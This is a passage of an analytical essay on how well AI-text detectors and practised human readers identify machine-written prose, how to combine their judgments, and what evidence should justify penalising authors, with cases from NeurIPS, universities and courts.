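|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 2025 version | None | Not tested | 3% when prompted to imitate, 97% after training on the author |
| Karr and colleagues, older abstracts | 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 3% | 36% when improved, 98.5% after the rewriting tool |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% |
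| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | Not tested | 32% |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% | Not scored |

When a model writes from a short prompt, it chooses the points, their order and nearly all the words. A rewrite keeps the original's content, technical terms and approximate length, so it carries fewer traces of the model. Of the 23 versions, GPT-5's was furthest in meaning from the originals, by an automatic measure of similarity, and Pangram detected it most easily. Muse-Glimmer's version, along with one other model's, was closest, and Pangram detected Muse-Glimmer's least. These results fit the explanation, but two models are weak evidence.

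Some of the misses may also be a matter of definition, since Pangram's makers may have meant to label some lightly edited texts human, while a researcher would count those labels as misses.

The detector's version also matters. *SnapJudge* compared two versions of Pangram on passages that leading models had written to fill gaps in mathematical papers, in the style of each paper. Version 3.3.2 caught 58% of the ordinary prose and 13% of the proofs, while version 4 caught 80% and 36%. Pangram's report on version 4 had not evaluated it on mathematical prompts. When the researchers lowered version 4's threshold until it flagged 0.1% of their human passages, it caught 91% of the prose and 88% of the proofs. Most of its failures on mathematics were therefore due to the threshold, as with the Kazakh classifier. The new threshold depends on about three of 3,000 human passages, so it is only approximate.

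Those figures are for passages in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to type their papers. Readers usually have only a PDF. On text extracted from a PDF, version 4 caught 32% of the proofs at its normal setting and 66% at the lower threshold. Detectors that the researchers trained on mathematical writing did better, and the one that uses an image of the page caught 92% of the proofs.

Language also affects detection. When Visokay and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on AI texts in languages other than English, it caught 71% of them. Someone would have to rerun the test on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites to know whether Pangram 4.1 still misses 80% of them.

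### When changed text leads to false flags

In the three tests by Karr, Epoch AI, and Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram flagged one of 5,801 human texts but missed thousands of AI rewrites. The errors are imbalanced because developers set the threshold on human writing, and a new model changes only the AI texts. The detector then catches fewer of them, but human texts score the same as before.

False flags can rise when the human writing, the detector or the rule for reading its verdicts changes. They rose when a text counted as AI if any of 23 detectors flagged it. Isley and colleagues also found many more false flags on old admissions essays when they counted the "mixed" label as AI. OriginalityAI flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, and 16 of those 19 were fiction. Pangram reported that its version 3.3 was slightly more likely than the previous version to flag human writing that someone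 had put through Google Translate. A student who writes in Korean and translates the result could therefore face a higher risk of a false flag than the overall rate implies.

Human editing can also change a verdict. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, each before and after a native speaker at an editing company corrected it. One of the researchers works for the company, which lets its editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the 13 publicly available detectors disagreed sharply. Binoculars flagged almost none, while four detectors that score the predictability of words flagged nearly all, before and after editing, so a flag from one of those four carries almost no information at those settings.

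The editing had opposite effects on two detectors. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the manuscripts before editing and 32% after, while MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 17% before and 8% after. Orion Newby said he had worked on his history essay with tutors, and this kind of help could raise or lower a detector's score without any use of AI. Park and colleagues didn't test Turnitin, Pangram or GPTZero, so the size of the effect on the detectors that universities pay for is unknown.

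False positives are hardest to measure on recent writing. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram 3.2 flagged 15% of the original abstracts from 2023–25, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. AI use seems a likelier explanation for the theology figure than theologians beginning to write like chatbots. Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, which by the rule of three puts its false positive rate on such texts below about 4%.

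### The age of the evidence on practised readers

Readers also face new models. OpenAI released o1-pro while Russell and colleagues were testing five practised readers. Four could still detect its articles, but the fifth missed most of them. The home-made detectors similarly worked on most new models but failed badly on a few.

Published tests of practised readers seem to have used only text from 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro), not newer ones. *Can Humans Tell?* appeared in 2026, but it tested members of the general public, and their failure is weak evidence about people who edit chatbot prose every day.

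Nakajima and Mizuno's study suggests that a reader who has learned one AI model's habits might have to learn several new ones for another. Two people compared 80 rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with the originals and noted the habits they saw. Maverick used "we" less often than the original in 28 of its 40 rewrites, but GPT-5 did so in only 7 of its 40. GPT-5 added em dashes in 13 rewrites, and Maverick never did. Both models used "show" and its variants less often, but only in about a third of their rewrites. The two people knew they were reading AI text and had the originals beside it, so the study doesn't measure how often they would have recognized it unprompted.

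Practised readers get new practice whenever they start using a new model and may adapt within days, although no one has measured how quickly they do. Pangram's updates take somewhat longer. According to Pangram's *Model Card* (2026), version 3.3, released in May, catches more text from GPT-5.4, which came out in March, and from its successors. OpenAI alone released eight versions in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and June 2026, and Russell and colleagues' five readers have no published results on any of them.

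## Combining readers and detectors

A new model can defeat a detector, a reader or both. An institution that uses both may hope that each will catch the other's mistakes, and how often that happens depends on how it combines them. There are four main ways:

- voting, in which several readers judge a text separately and the majority decides
- averaging, in which a formula turns readers' ratings and detectors' scores into one number
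- flagging and review, in which a detector scores every text and a reader examines only those it flags
- advice, in which a reader sees the detector's score and may overrule it

Detector companies tend to recommend flagging text and then reviewing it. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, describes a flag as "a kick-off to a conversation" between teacher and student. Similar advice to universities is that a score can justify a closer look but not a verdict. This advice is close to what many teachers do. Michigan Public (2025) describes John Grady, a high school teacher near Cleveland, who puts every essay through GPTZero and then weighs the result with other evidence. He calls the score "something to hang your hat on".

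### If the judges err independently

Suppose that five readers each wrongly flag a share p of human texts, and that one reader's mistakes have no connection with another's. A majority wrongly flags a text when three, four or five readers do:

majority's false positive rate = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The practised readers in Russell and colleagues' study had an average false positive rate of 5.6% and an average true positive rate of 87%. If five readers with those rates judged each text independently and decided by majority vote, the rates would be 0.16% and 98%.

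Voting helps weak readers much less. The lecturers who judged the German theses individually caught 57% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones. A panel of five such lecturers would catch 63% and wrongly flag 25%.

Flagging and review requires two judges to agree, so independent rates multiply. If the detector has a false positive rate of 0.5% and the reader 4%, both flag a human text 0.02% of the time. True positive rates of 95% and 90% fall to 85.5%. For 1,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, the arrangements compare like this:

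| Who must flag the essay | AI essays caught, of 100 | Human essays flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone (95% and 0.5%) | 95 | 4.5 |
| One reader alone (90% and 4%) | 90 | 36 |
| Detector and reader both | 85.5 | 0.2 |
| Detector or reader, either one | 99.5 | 40 |
| Most of five readers (87% and 5.6% each) | 98 | 1.5 |

Adding a reader's review to the detector raises total mistakes from 9.5 to about 15, because the reader clears nearly ten AI essays for every four or so innocent students. This is worthwhile only for an institution that considers a false accusation much worse than a missed AI essay, as most universities say they do.

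Averaging readers' probability estimates takes their confidence into account, which a majority vote does not. If three readers put the chance of AI authorship at 55% and two put it at 5%, a vote flags the text by three to two, but the average is only 35%. However, a plain average gives too little weight to very confident judges. If a detector gives 99.9% and a reader gives 20%, the average is 60%. If both figures are calibrated on an even mix of human and AI texts and the judges err independently, the odds should be multiplied instead, which gives 999 × 0.25, or about 250 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

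The two formulas give very different results for the same text. Multiplying is correct only if extreme inputs are justified, and some detectors give thousands of human texts scores above 0.95. It is safer to fit the weights on texts of known origin, as Sarbin did for college grades.

### Shared cues

Independence is a strong assumption because readers learn many of the same signs. Suppose one human text in ten happens to sound like a chatbot, and each reader wrongly flags 38% of those texts and 2% of the others, which still averages 5.6%. A majority of five readers then wrongly flags 28% of the chatbot-sounding texts and almost none of the rest. That is 2.8% of all human texts, nearly 18 times the rate for independent readers. If each reader flagged 60% of the chatbot-sounding texts, a larger panel would wrongly flag them even more often.

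The five practised readers probably overlapped less than this on professional journalism, because their majority flagged none of 150 human articles, a result that would have about a 1% chance in the example. But the majority's one error, a missed AI-generated article, came from shared cues. According to Russell and colleagues, the three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too little to object to in either, and outvoted the other two.

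A reader and a detector may make a better pair than two readers. In 2019, Ippolito and colleagues found that people noticed errors of meaning while programs picked up statistical regularities. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between detectors' accuracy and readers' accuracy, which could be due to chance (p = 0.113). This mildly supports pairing them, though it doesn't show that there is no correlation.

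Several detectors may be less independent than they look. Yang and colleagues found that detectors that need no training on labelled examples mostly performed better and worse on the same kinds of edited Chinese text, even though they calculate their scores differently. Trained classifiers varied more. If three detectors of the first type agree, a lecturer therefore has less evidence than three independent detectors would provide.

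### Seeing the score first

When a reader reviews the texts a detector flags, their joint false positive rate is the detector's rate multiplied by the share of its false flags that the reader confirms. If their errors are independent, that share is 4%, the reader's usual error rate. But the reader knows that the detector flagged every text under review. If that knowledge, or a cue that causes errors in both, leads the reader to confirm half of the false flags, the joint rate is 0.25%, more than twelve times the 0.02% expected under independence.

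A reader who confirms every flag does no worse than the detector alone. The harm comes when a committee treats the reader's and detector's flags as independent evidence. With the rates above, the detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 190 and the reader's has a ratio of 22.5, so together they would have a ratio of 4,275 if they were independent. If the reader only followed the detector's score, the combined ratio is still 190.

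Institutions can easily remove part of this problem by mixing flagged essays with unflagged ones and hiding the scores until the reader has written down a verdict. This prevents the score from influencing the verdict, but the reader and the detector can still rely on the same cues.

### Groups that talk

Committees usually discuss a case, and two experiments have tested whether discussion improves detection. Both gave people three-paragraph news articles in which a model had written one paragraph and asked them to identify it, so guessing would give 33% accuracy.

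Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, recruited 18 people with degrees and experience in writing. Working alone, they were right about paragraphs by GPT-2 56.1% of the time. In groups of three, after discussing the articles on video calls of one and a half to three hours, they were right 68.9% of the time. Crowdworkers who could see earlier workers' choices were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% for those who couldn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

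Voting without discussion might have produced most of the experts' gain. If three readers who are each right 56% of the time vote independently, with wrong answers spread evenly and ties broken at random, their vote is right about 65% of the time.

In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 49 freelancers judge 14 articles containing paragraphs by GPT-2 or GPT-3.5, first alone and then in 20 groups of two or three. Half of the groups had a chatbot that asked questions to keep the discussion going but never suggested an answer. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8% in the groups without the chatbot, and from 48.9% to 57.4% in those with it. Some of the gain may come from judging the same articles a second time.

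Groups that had the chatbot reached full agreement on 95% of the articles, compared with 85% for the others, but they were not significantly more accurate. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the group is right. Agreement between people who haven't talked can be weak evidence too. *Confidence without consensus?*, a 2026 study of urology abstracts, found that neither the reviewers' confidence nor their agreement with each other indicated when they were right.

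### Showing readers why

The earliest evidence that a program can help readers identify AI-generated text comes from GLTR (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), a tool that colours each word by how predictable it was to a language model. Words among the model's ten most likely choices are green, others in the top 100 are yellow, others in the top 1,000 are red, and the rest are purple. Human text had far more red and purple than AI text of the time, which was almost entirely green and yellow.

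Thirty-five students in a language technology class judged five texts without GLTR's colour highlighting, took a short tutorial, then judged five with it, spending up to 90 seconds on each text. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of the five texts in each round were AI-generated, so labelling every text as AI would have been 60% accurate, better than the students did unaided. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the highlighted round always came second. GLTR was also no longer much use as models changed. When researchers later ran it on text from 19 newer generators, its average F1 was 56%.

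More recent tools try to explain a detector's verdict in other ways. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested three of them, SHAP, Anchor and LIME, which point to the features behind a score. Participants predicted a detector's verdict on a text before and after seeing explanations. SHAP and Anchor made no significant difference to their predictions. LIME made their predictions 13% worse, although they rated it the most useful of the three.

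Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, built a detector whose main output is a marked-up text with a reason for each mark. In one AI passage about computer networks, it flags a muddled sentence in which one of two machines acts as "both" and the other as the client. A reader can check this problem without trusting the detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 64% of AI texts. Its explanations won 72.3% of comparisons on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, but these comparisons did not test whether the explanations help people judge texts more accurately.

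During part of its training, the program was given a text's label, human or AI, and had to write annotations to match. This teaches it to justify an answer as well as to find one. If its verdict is wrong, plausible reasons could mislead a reader more than a percentage alone would.

### When the human has the last word

The broadest evidence on advice from programs comes from outside text detection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, a program alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the program's suggestion.

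The differences are measured as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. The shortfall was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a marker does when labelling a text "human" or "AI".

The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the program, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the program was better, the combination lost to it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments, with the same program accuracy, are a good illustration:

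| Task | Program alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the program. Showing people the program's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Their experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the two by 0.35, though only 171 comparisons measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This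 is a correlation, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

Like the people judging hotel reviews, an ordinary reader who sees a good detector's score will be much more accurate than without it, but less accurate than the detector alone. It is harder to decide how to combine a practised reader with a detector, since the best of these readers are nearly as accurate as the best detectors. The finding on division of labour suggests giving such a reader a different job from the detector's. The detector could score the wording while the reader looks up the references and compares the argument with what the course covered.

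### When overruling helps

Clinicians and baseball fans both did worse when they could depart from a rule that was right 70% of the time. A more accurate rule leaves less room for improvement. In the example of 1,000 essays, the detector flags about 100, 4.5 of them wrongly. A reader who overrules more than nine flags lowers the overall accuracy, even if those include every wrong flag, because more than half of the overrulings would clear AI essays.

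Counting mistakes equally isn't the only way to judge an overruling, however. The table below shows the chance that AI wrote a flagged essay after a reader disagrees with the flag, assuming that the reader judged it independently:

| Evidence | If AI wrote a tenth of the essays | If AI wrote one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's flag alone | 95% | 66% |
| Flag, but a lecturer as accurate as those who read the German theses says "human" | 93% | 56% |
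| Flag, but a practised reader (90% and 4%) says "human" | 69% | 17% |

The practised reader's dissent is strong evidence against the flag, while the lecturer's is almost none. Where the base rate of AI use is low, the practised reader's dissent makes the flag probably wrong. Where it is high, the flag is still more likely right than wrong, although a 69% probability is a much weaker basis for an accusation than 95%.

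A broken-leg fact, such as the existence of a printed copy from 1987, doesn't depend on the reader's skill. Such facts can overrule a detector's "human" verdict as well as an AI flag.

A third sort of reason is that a reader may know the detector's error rate doesn't apply to this text, for example because it is only 40 words long or because the student wrote it in Korean and put it through a translation program. This is a good reason to ignore the score, but it doesn't justify relying on the reader's own impression instead, unless someone has tested the reader on short or translated texts.

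### Practised readers with a current detector

There is almost no direct evidence on the most promising pair, a practised reader and a current detector. No published experiment seems to have had practised readers judge text from 2026 models with and without a detector's score. Studies that include both readers and detectors usually test them separately. For example, *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* (2025) compares three detectors with five raters on the same articles about healthcare simulation but does not combine their verdicts. *Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection* (2023) follows individual experts as they use a detector's explanations. One expert concluded that AI passages tend to be shorter and less detailed, but this rule of thumb comes from one session and may no longer hold.

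Readers and Pangram separately classified the same 300 articles in Russell and colleagues' study, so the published results allow a rough estimate of their combined performance. Pangram and the readers' majority vote each missed a different one of the 150 AI articles. Only Pangram mislabeled human articles as AI, four in total.

Requiring both the readers' vote and the detector to flag a text would have caught 148 of the 150 AI-generated texts with no false flags. Accepting a flag from either would have caught all 150, with four false flags. Neither rule clearly improves on the readers' vote alone.

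A single reader reviewing Pangram's flags is a more realistic arrangement. Reader 5, the most careful of the group about human articles, would have cleared at least three of the four human articles that Pangram wrongly flagged, but also nine or ten AI articles that it correctly flagged. This is close to what we would expect if the reader and Pangram made errors independently, but the evidence is limited to four mistakes by an old version of Pangram and to AI articles by models from 2024.

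The reconstruction also can't show what Reader 5 would have done after seeing Pangram's verdict. Testing that would require showing readers some deliberately wrong scores. Silicon Canals describes a study published in June 2026 that applied this method to marking. Sofoklis Goulas and two colleagues gave 1,339 Greek teachers student work with a false mark, which they attributed to an AI or a human colleague.

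Showing readers invented detector scores would reveal whether the scores anchor their judgments, but not whether readers can correct a detector's real false positives, because those texts may also sound like AI to people. Testing whether they can requires real false positives, which good detectors rarely produce. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% for version 4, so collecting 50 false positives at that rate would take about 1.2 million human texts.

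## When a judgment is strong enough to penalise someone

Universities, conferences and publishers already act on judgments about AI authorship, without waiting for anyone to test practised readers alongside current detectors. A judgment can lead to a second look at the text, an inquiry in which the author has to explain how they wrote it, or a penalty such as a zero, a rejected paper or a cancelled book contract.

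A second look does not harm an innocent author if the flag stays private, but an inquiry takes time and causes worry, and a penalty can do far more harm. Linthorst (2026), in *Student eist 20 duizend euro van Tilburg University*, reports the case of an international student who had put quotation marks around his own summaries of sources in the footnotes of his master's thesis. The examination board called this plagiarism and told him to write a new thesis. The accusation failed, but it had delayed him by almost a year, and he is claiming €20,000 in damages. The case did not involve AI, but a false accusation of AI use could delay a student just as long.

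### Setting the bar

Let p be the probability that AI wrote a text, given all the evidence. Call the cost of penalising an innocent author c_FP and the cost of letting an AI text pass c_FN, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A committee that penalises the author expects a cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. One that does nothing expects a cost of p × c_FN. Penalising is the cheaper choice when

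p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false accusation is 50 times as bad as a miss, the probability of guilt must be above 50/51, or about 98%, to justify a penalty. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a ratio of 10 and a threshold of about 91%. A committee has to choose the ratio, and it makes sense to choose a higher one for expulsion than for a compulsory workshop.

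The odds that AI wrote a flagged text are the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Combining this with the bar gives the likelihood ratio that a flag needs in order to justify acting, where b is the base rate:

likelihood ratio > (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − b) / b

The same formula covers a second look and an inquiry, with lower costs for acting wrongly. The cost ratios in this table are invented, and AI wrote a tenth of the texts:

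| What the flag leads to | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with a miss | Bar | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look | One fifth | 17% | 1.8 |
| Inquiry | Equal | 50% | 9 |
| Penalty | 50 times | 98% | 450 |

The lecturers who judged German theses had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, so their suspicions wouldn't justify even a second look. A practised reader with average accuracy catches 87% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5.6% of human ones, a ratio of about 16. A flag from that reader puts the chance of AI authorship at 63%, which is enough for an inquiry but far from enough for a penalty. A majority vote of five such readers could wrongly flag as many as 2% of human texts, and at that rate its flag puts the chance at 85%. A detector that catches 97% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones has a ratio of 970, and its flag puts the chance at 99%.

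Turnitin reports a false positive rate of about 1%, which is too high for a flag to justify a penalty. Even if Turnitin caught every AI essay, it would flag AI essays at only 100 times the rate of human ones. If 10% of essays were AI-written, a flagged essay would then have about a 92% chance of being one of them.

It also takes a lot of evidence to show that a judge is accurate enough. A reader who catches 87% of AI texts needs a false positive rate below 0.19%. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1,550 human-written texts judged without a mistake. Russell and colleagues' readers took six to eight minutes per article, so at their pace this would take about 180 hours of reading.

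Many institutions use a much lower bar than 98%. Adelphi University's code of conduct requires a "preponderance" of the relevant information, according to Marber's ruling in the Newby case. This usually means more likely than not, or above 50%. That bar is right only if a false accusation is no worse than a missed case. By that standard, a committee could penalise an author on one practised reader's word, and 37 in 100 of those penalties would fall on innocent people. In a 2025 appeal at the Dutch Open Universiteit, a student accused of cheating in an online exam argued that settled case law required the university to establish fraud beyond reasonable doubt, and that its inferences from sounds and eye movements were subjective.

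### When the text is unlike the tested ones

All these percentages assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the text in question as on the test texts. The table shows how the percentages change if the error rates differ, again assuming that AI wrote a tenth of the texts. The altered rates are hypothetical, except that Pangram did catch only about a fifth of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

| Judge | Kind of text | AI texts caught / human texts flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
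|---|---|---|---|
| One practised reader | Like those tested | 87% / 5.6% | 63% |
| One practised reader | By learners of English, wrongly flagged three times as often | 87% / 16.8% | 37% |
| Vote of five | Like those tested, highest plausible false positive rate | 99% / 2% | 85% |
| Vote of five | Like those tested, a tenth of that rate | 99% / 0.2% | 98% |
| Detector | Like those tested | 97% / 0.1% | 99% |
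| Detector | By writers it wrongly flags ten times as often | 97% / 1% | 92% |
| Detector | By a new model that it mostly misses | 20% / 0.1% | 96% |
| Detector | Both | 20% / 1% | 69% |

A change in the human writing reduces the reliability of a flag more than a new AI model does. If a detector misses four-fifths of a new model's text, it catches few cheats, but a text it flags still has a 96% chance of being AI-generated. If it wrongly flags some group of writers ten times as often, a flag on their work no longer justifies a penalty.

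The chance that a flagged text is AI-written depends as much on the base rate as on the judge. If AI wrote one text in 100, that chance is 91% for a text flagged by the detector, 33% for one flagged by the vote and 14% for one flagged by the single reader. At a base rate of 60%, it rises to 99% for the vote and 96% for the single reader. A chatbot wrote part or all of nearly 60% of Dutch master's theses from the past year, according to Cursor's *RTL* (2026), an article on Eindhoven University of Technology's news site about research by the broadcaster RTL.

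That last result should worry a committee. If 99% of a class used a chatbot, the rule would penalise every student on the basis of their classmates' behaviour, before anyone had read an essay. One remedy is to use the same cautious base rate for everybody, such as 10%, even when the true rate is higher, so that a penalty requires strong evidence from the student's own text. Judging students individually in this way lets more AI texts through.

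### A conference rejects 178 papers

The position paper track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, publishes papers that argue for a view. For 2026, its chairs required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They enforced this with the detector Pangram 3.3.2, which gave 28% of the 969 submissions a score of 100% (NeurIPS, 2026).

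Pangram divides a paper into stretches of 250 to 350 words, and its score is the share of stretches it classifies as AI-generated. The chairs worried that a few AI sentences could make Pangram flag a whole stretch, so they cut the stretches to about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The test became more conservative, but it also missed more AI-written papers. Only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT reached 90%.

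In a control test on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, Pangram's default setting scored every paper below 50%. By the rule of three, this puts the false positive rate on such papers below about 2%. In another test, GPT-5.5 altered 100-word passages from ten of those papers in a dozen ways, from fixing the spelling to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones.

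The chairs then sorted the papers using the score and some facts about the authors:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another paper rejected this way | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors had declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
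| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved that they had complied |

There was no right of appeal "under standard circumstances" for the 178 papers in the first three rows, 18.4% of the total. For the other 123, a version history was due by June 15. It had to show the paper before any use of AI, just after the heaviest AI edits, and as submitted, and it had to come with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance.

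The scores look like strong evidence of AI prose. In later tests, the same Pangram version wrongly flagged one in 5,000 human abstracts, though those tests used the default settings. The further conditions are harder to defend. Having several solo papers may well raise the odds of AI use. *An analysis of AI generated content*, a LessWrong post that applied the chairs' thresholds to workshop papers, found that solo papers and papers by repeat first authors scored higher than average. But a co-author can fall under the second row because of someone else's paper.

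Under the rule about declarations, someone who truthfully declared no AI use could lose the right to appeal at a score of 50%, while someone who admitted some use could keep it at scores up to 90%. The chairs evidently wanted to punish false declarations, but a declaration is false only if Pangram is right, so it can't serve as extra evidence that Pangram is right.

The chairs argued that the research community shouldn't have to distinguish careful AI users from careless ones, and put the burden of proof on authors. That is reasonable for the 123 borderline papers. But for the 178, even if each rejection was 99% likely to be correct, we would expect one or two mistakes, and the authors affected had no ordinary way to point them out. Some journals are screening too. Nakajima and Mizuno report that PNAS Nexus lists Pangram among its tools for assessing submissions.

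### Penalties without a verdict

The American master's program that Isley and colleagues studied also forbade AI, and by 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of its applicants. The admissions office did not use a detector or hold inquiries. Yet in 2023 and 2024, each AI essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points after adjusting for some 400 characteristics, or 2.6 points after also adjusting for the quality of the essays. A typical AI user submitted more than two such essays, which lowered their chance by about 6 points on the second estimate.

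The researchers then asked five admissions officers to rate essays for quality and say how likely it was that AI had written each one. Half the essays were probably AI-generated. The officers had an AUROC of 0.70, and GPTZero agreed with them on 68% of the essays they thought were AI. They also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for whether GPTZero had flagged them. An applicant who merely sounds like a chatbot may therefore lose marks because of a mistaken suspicion and never find out, whereas a formal accusation would give them a chance to respond.

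Publishers have put strict clauses about AI into book contracts and use Pangram to check manuscripts, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in The Week's *Pangram* (2026). Jerry Falade's agents could withdraw his crime novel without establishing who wrote it.

Literary prizes have had to decide whether writers used AI. Pangram rated a winning story in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as entirely AI-generated, and *Granta* asked Claude to assess it. Desai and colleagues note that the author was nevertheless cleared of misconduct, as was Kundizeza over the Caine Prize. An organiser who requires 98% certainty should clear many people who probably used AI.

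Detectors also burden writers who face no accusation, and the formula leaves that burden out. The Week also quotes Alex Kirshner of *Slate*, who runs his articles through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say that editors' detectors wrongly flagged them and who wonder what triggered the flag.

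### What the courts looked at

Courts have mostly examined how institutions reached their decisions. In the Newby case, Marber explained that New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. She ordered Adelphi to expunge the finding from Newby's record without ruling on whether a Turnitin score of 100% is good evidence. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case counted as "nondisciplinary", despite the zero and the compulsory course.

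The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, examined the evidence in more detail in the summer of 2026. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes three rulings in which the court required solid evidence of AI fraud. One involved a marketing student at Groningen whose thesis bibliography listed sources that didn't exist. He had an earlier version with no invented sources, and he admitted at once that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list afterwards, which he called carelessness.

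The examination board still found fraud, because the main text cited three sources that were missing from the bibliography. It assumed AI had invented these too. The judge searched for them online and quickly found a relevant publication for each, with the right author and year. According to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026), the court held that the university should have doubted that there was fraud.

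Two other students lost their cases, one of them from Rotterdam, according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. A court in Dubai also upheld a master's student's dismissal, citing academic misconduct and fabricated references, Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*.

Invented references were part of the evidence in both Groningen and Dubai. They have a big advantage over a feeling about style because anyone can look them up, but someone has to do it. The Groningen board had the right kind of evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a judge found the error with a short online search.

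### Should the detector decide?

The case for penalising an author on a detector's flag alone runs as follows:

1. Someone has measured the detector's error rates on texts like this one, and a flag clears the bar.
2. The detector flags what the rules forbid.
3. The institution chose the detector, version and threshold before seeing the text.
4. A committee that weighed the flag against its own impressions would make more mistakes.

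Therefore the flag should settle the matter.

Seventy years of research on clinical judgment supports the last premise, except where there are broken-leg facts, and any institution can satisfy the third. The best detectors have a false positive rate low enough to satisfy the first, at least on ordinary English prose. Pangram claims to wrongly flag one in 24,000 human-written texts. Suppose 20,000 students each submit eight essays a year and write nine-tenths of them without AI. At its claimed rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about six essays a year, while a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 144. A university that relied on its lecturers' suspicions would probably do much worse.

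A student such as Newby can still dispute the first premise, because nobody has measured the detector on texts like theirs. If a student's style triggers the detector once, it will probably do so again. A second flag on the same writer is then weak evidence, though a committee may see it as a pattern of cheating.

The second premise fails wherever the rules allow some AI help, because a draft polished with AI can contain a lot of AI wording. An institution could avoid this problem by changing its rule to refuse any text that a named version of a detector scores above 90%, much as it refuses papers over the word limit. The score itself would then break the rule, so nobody would have to infer who wrote the text. The NeurIPS chairs came close to this when they objected to work that is "immediately recognisable" as AI-generated, because it burdens reviewers.

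Such a rule is fair only if authors can check the score before they submit and the consequence is a request to rewrite. It would push more people to revise their own sentences for a machine, as Kirshner does, and cheats could also revise until they passed. But nobody would be accused of lying. A university that records the result as dishonesty is making a claim about what the student did, and needs evidence for it.

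### Should an expert decide?

One argument for leaving the decision to an expert is that the majority vote of the five practised readers made one mistake in 300 articles. Unlike a statistical detector, a teacher also knows the course and the student, can give reasons that the accused can answer, and takes responsibility for the decision.

The five readers' vote is impressive, but an accusation usually comes from one person whose accuracy nobody has tested. If AI wrote a tenth of the texts, even a text flagged by Reader 5, the most reliable of the five, would have only an 89% chance of being AI-written.

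A university could test its own markers and appoint only the best to a panel. All five of Russell and colleagues' readers together cost about $14 per article, which is cheap compared with a lawsuit. A panel could be most useful where a detector's flag gives only a 92% chance that the text is AI-generated. If the panel's vote had a likelihood ratio of 50 and agreed with the detector, and its errors were independent of the detector's, that chance would rise to 99.8%.

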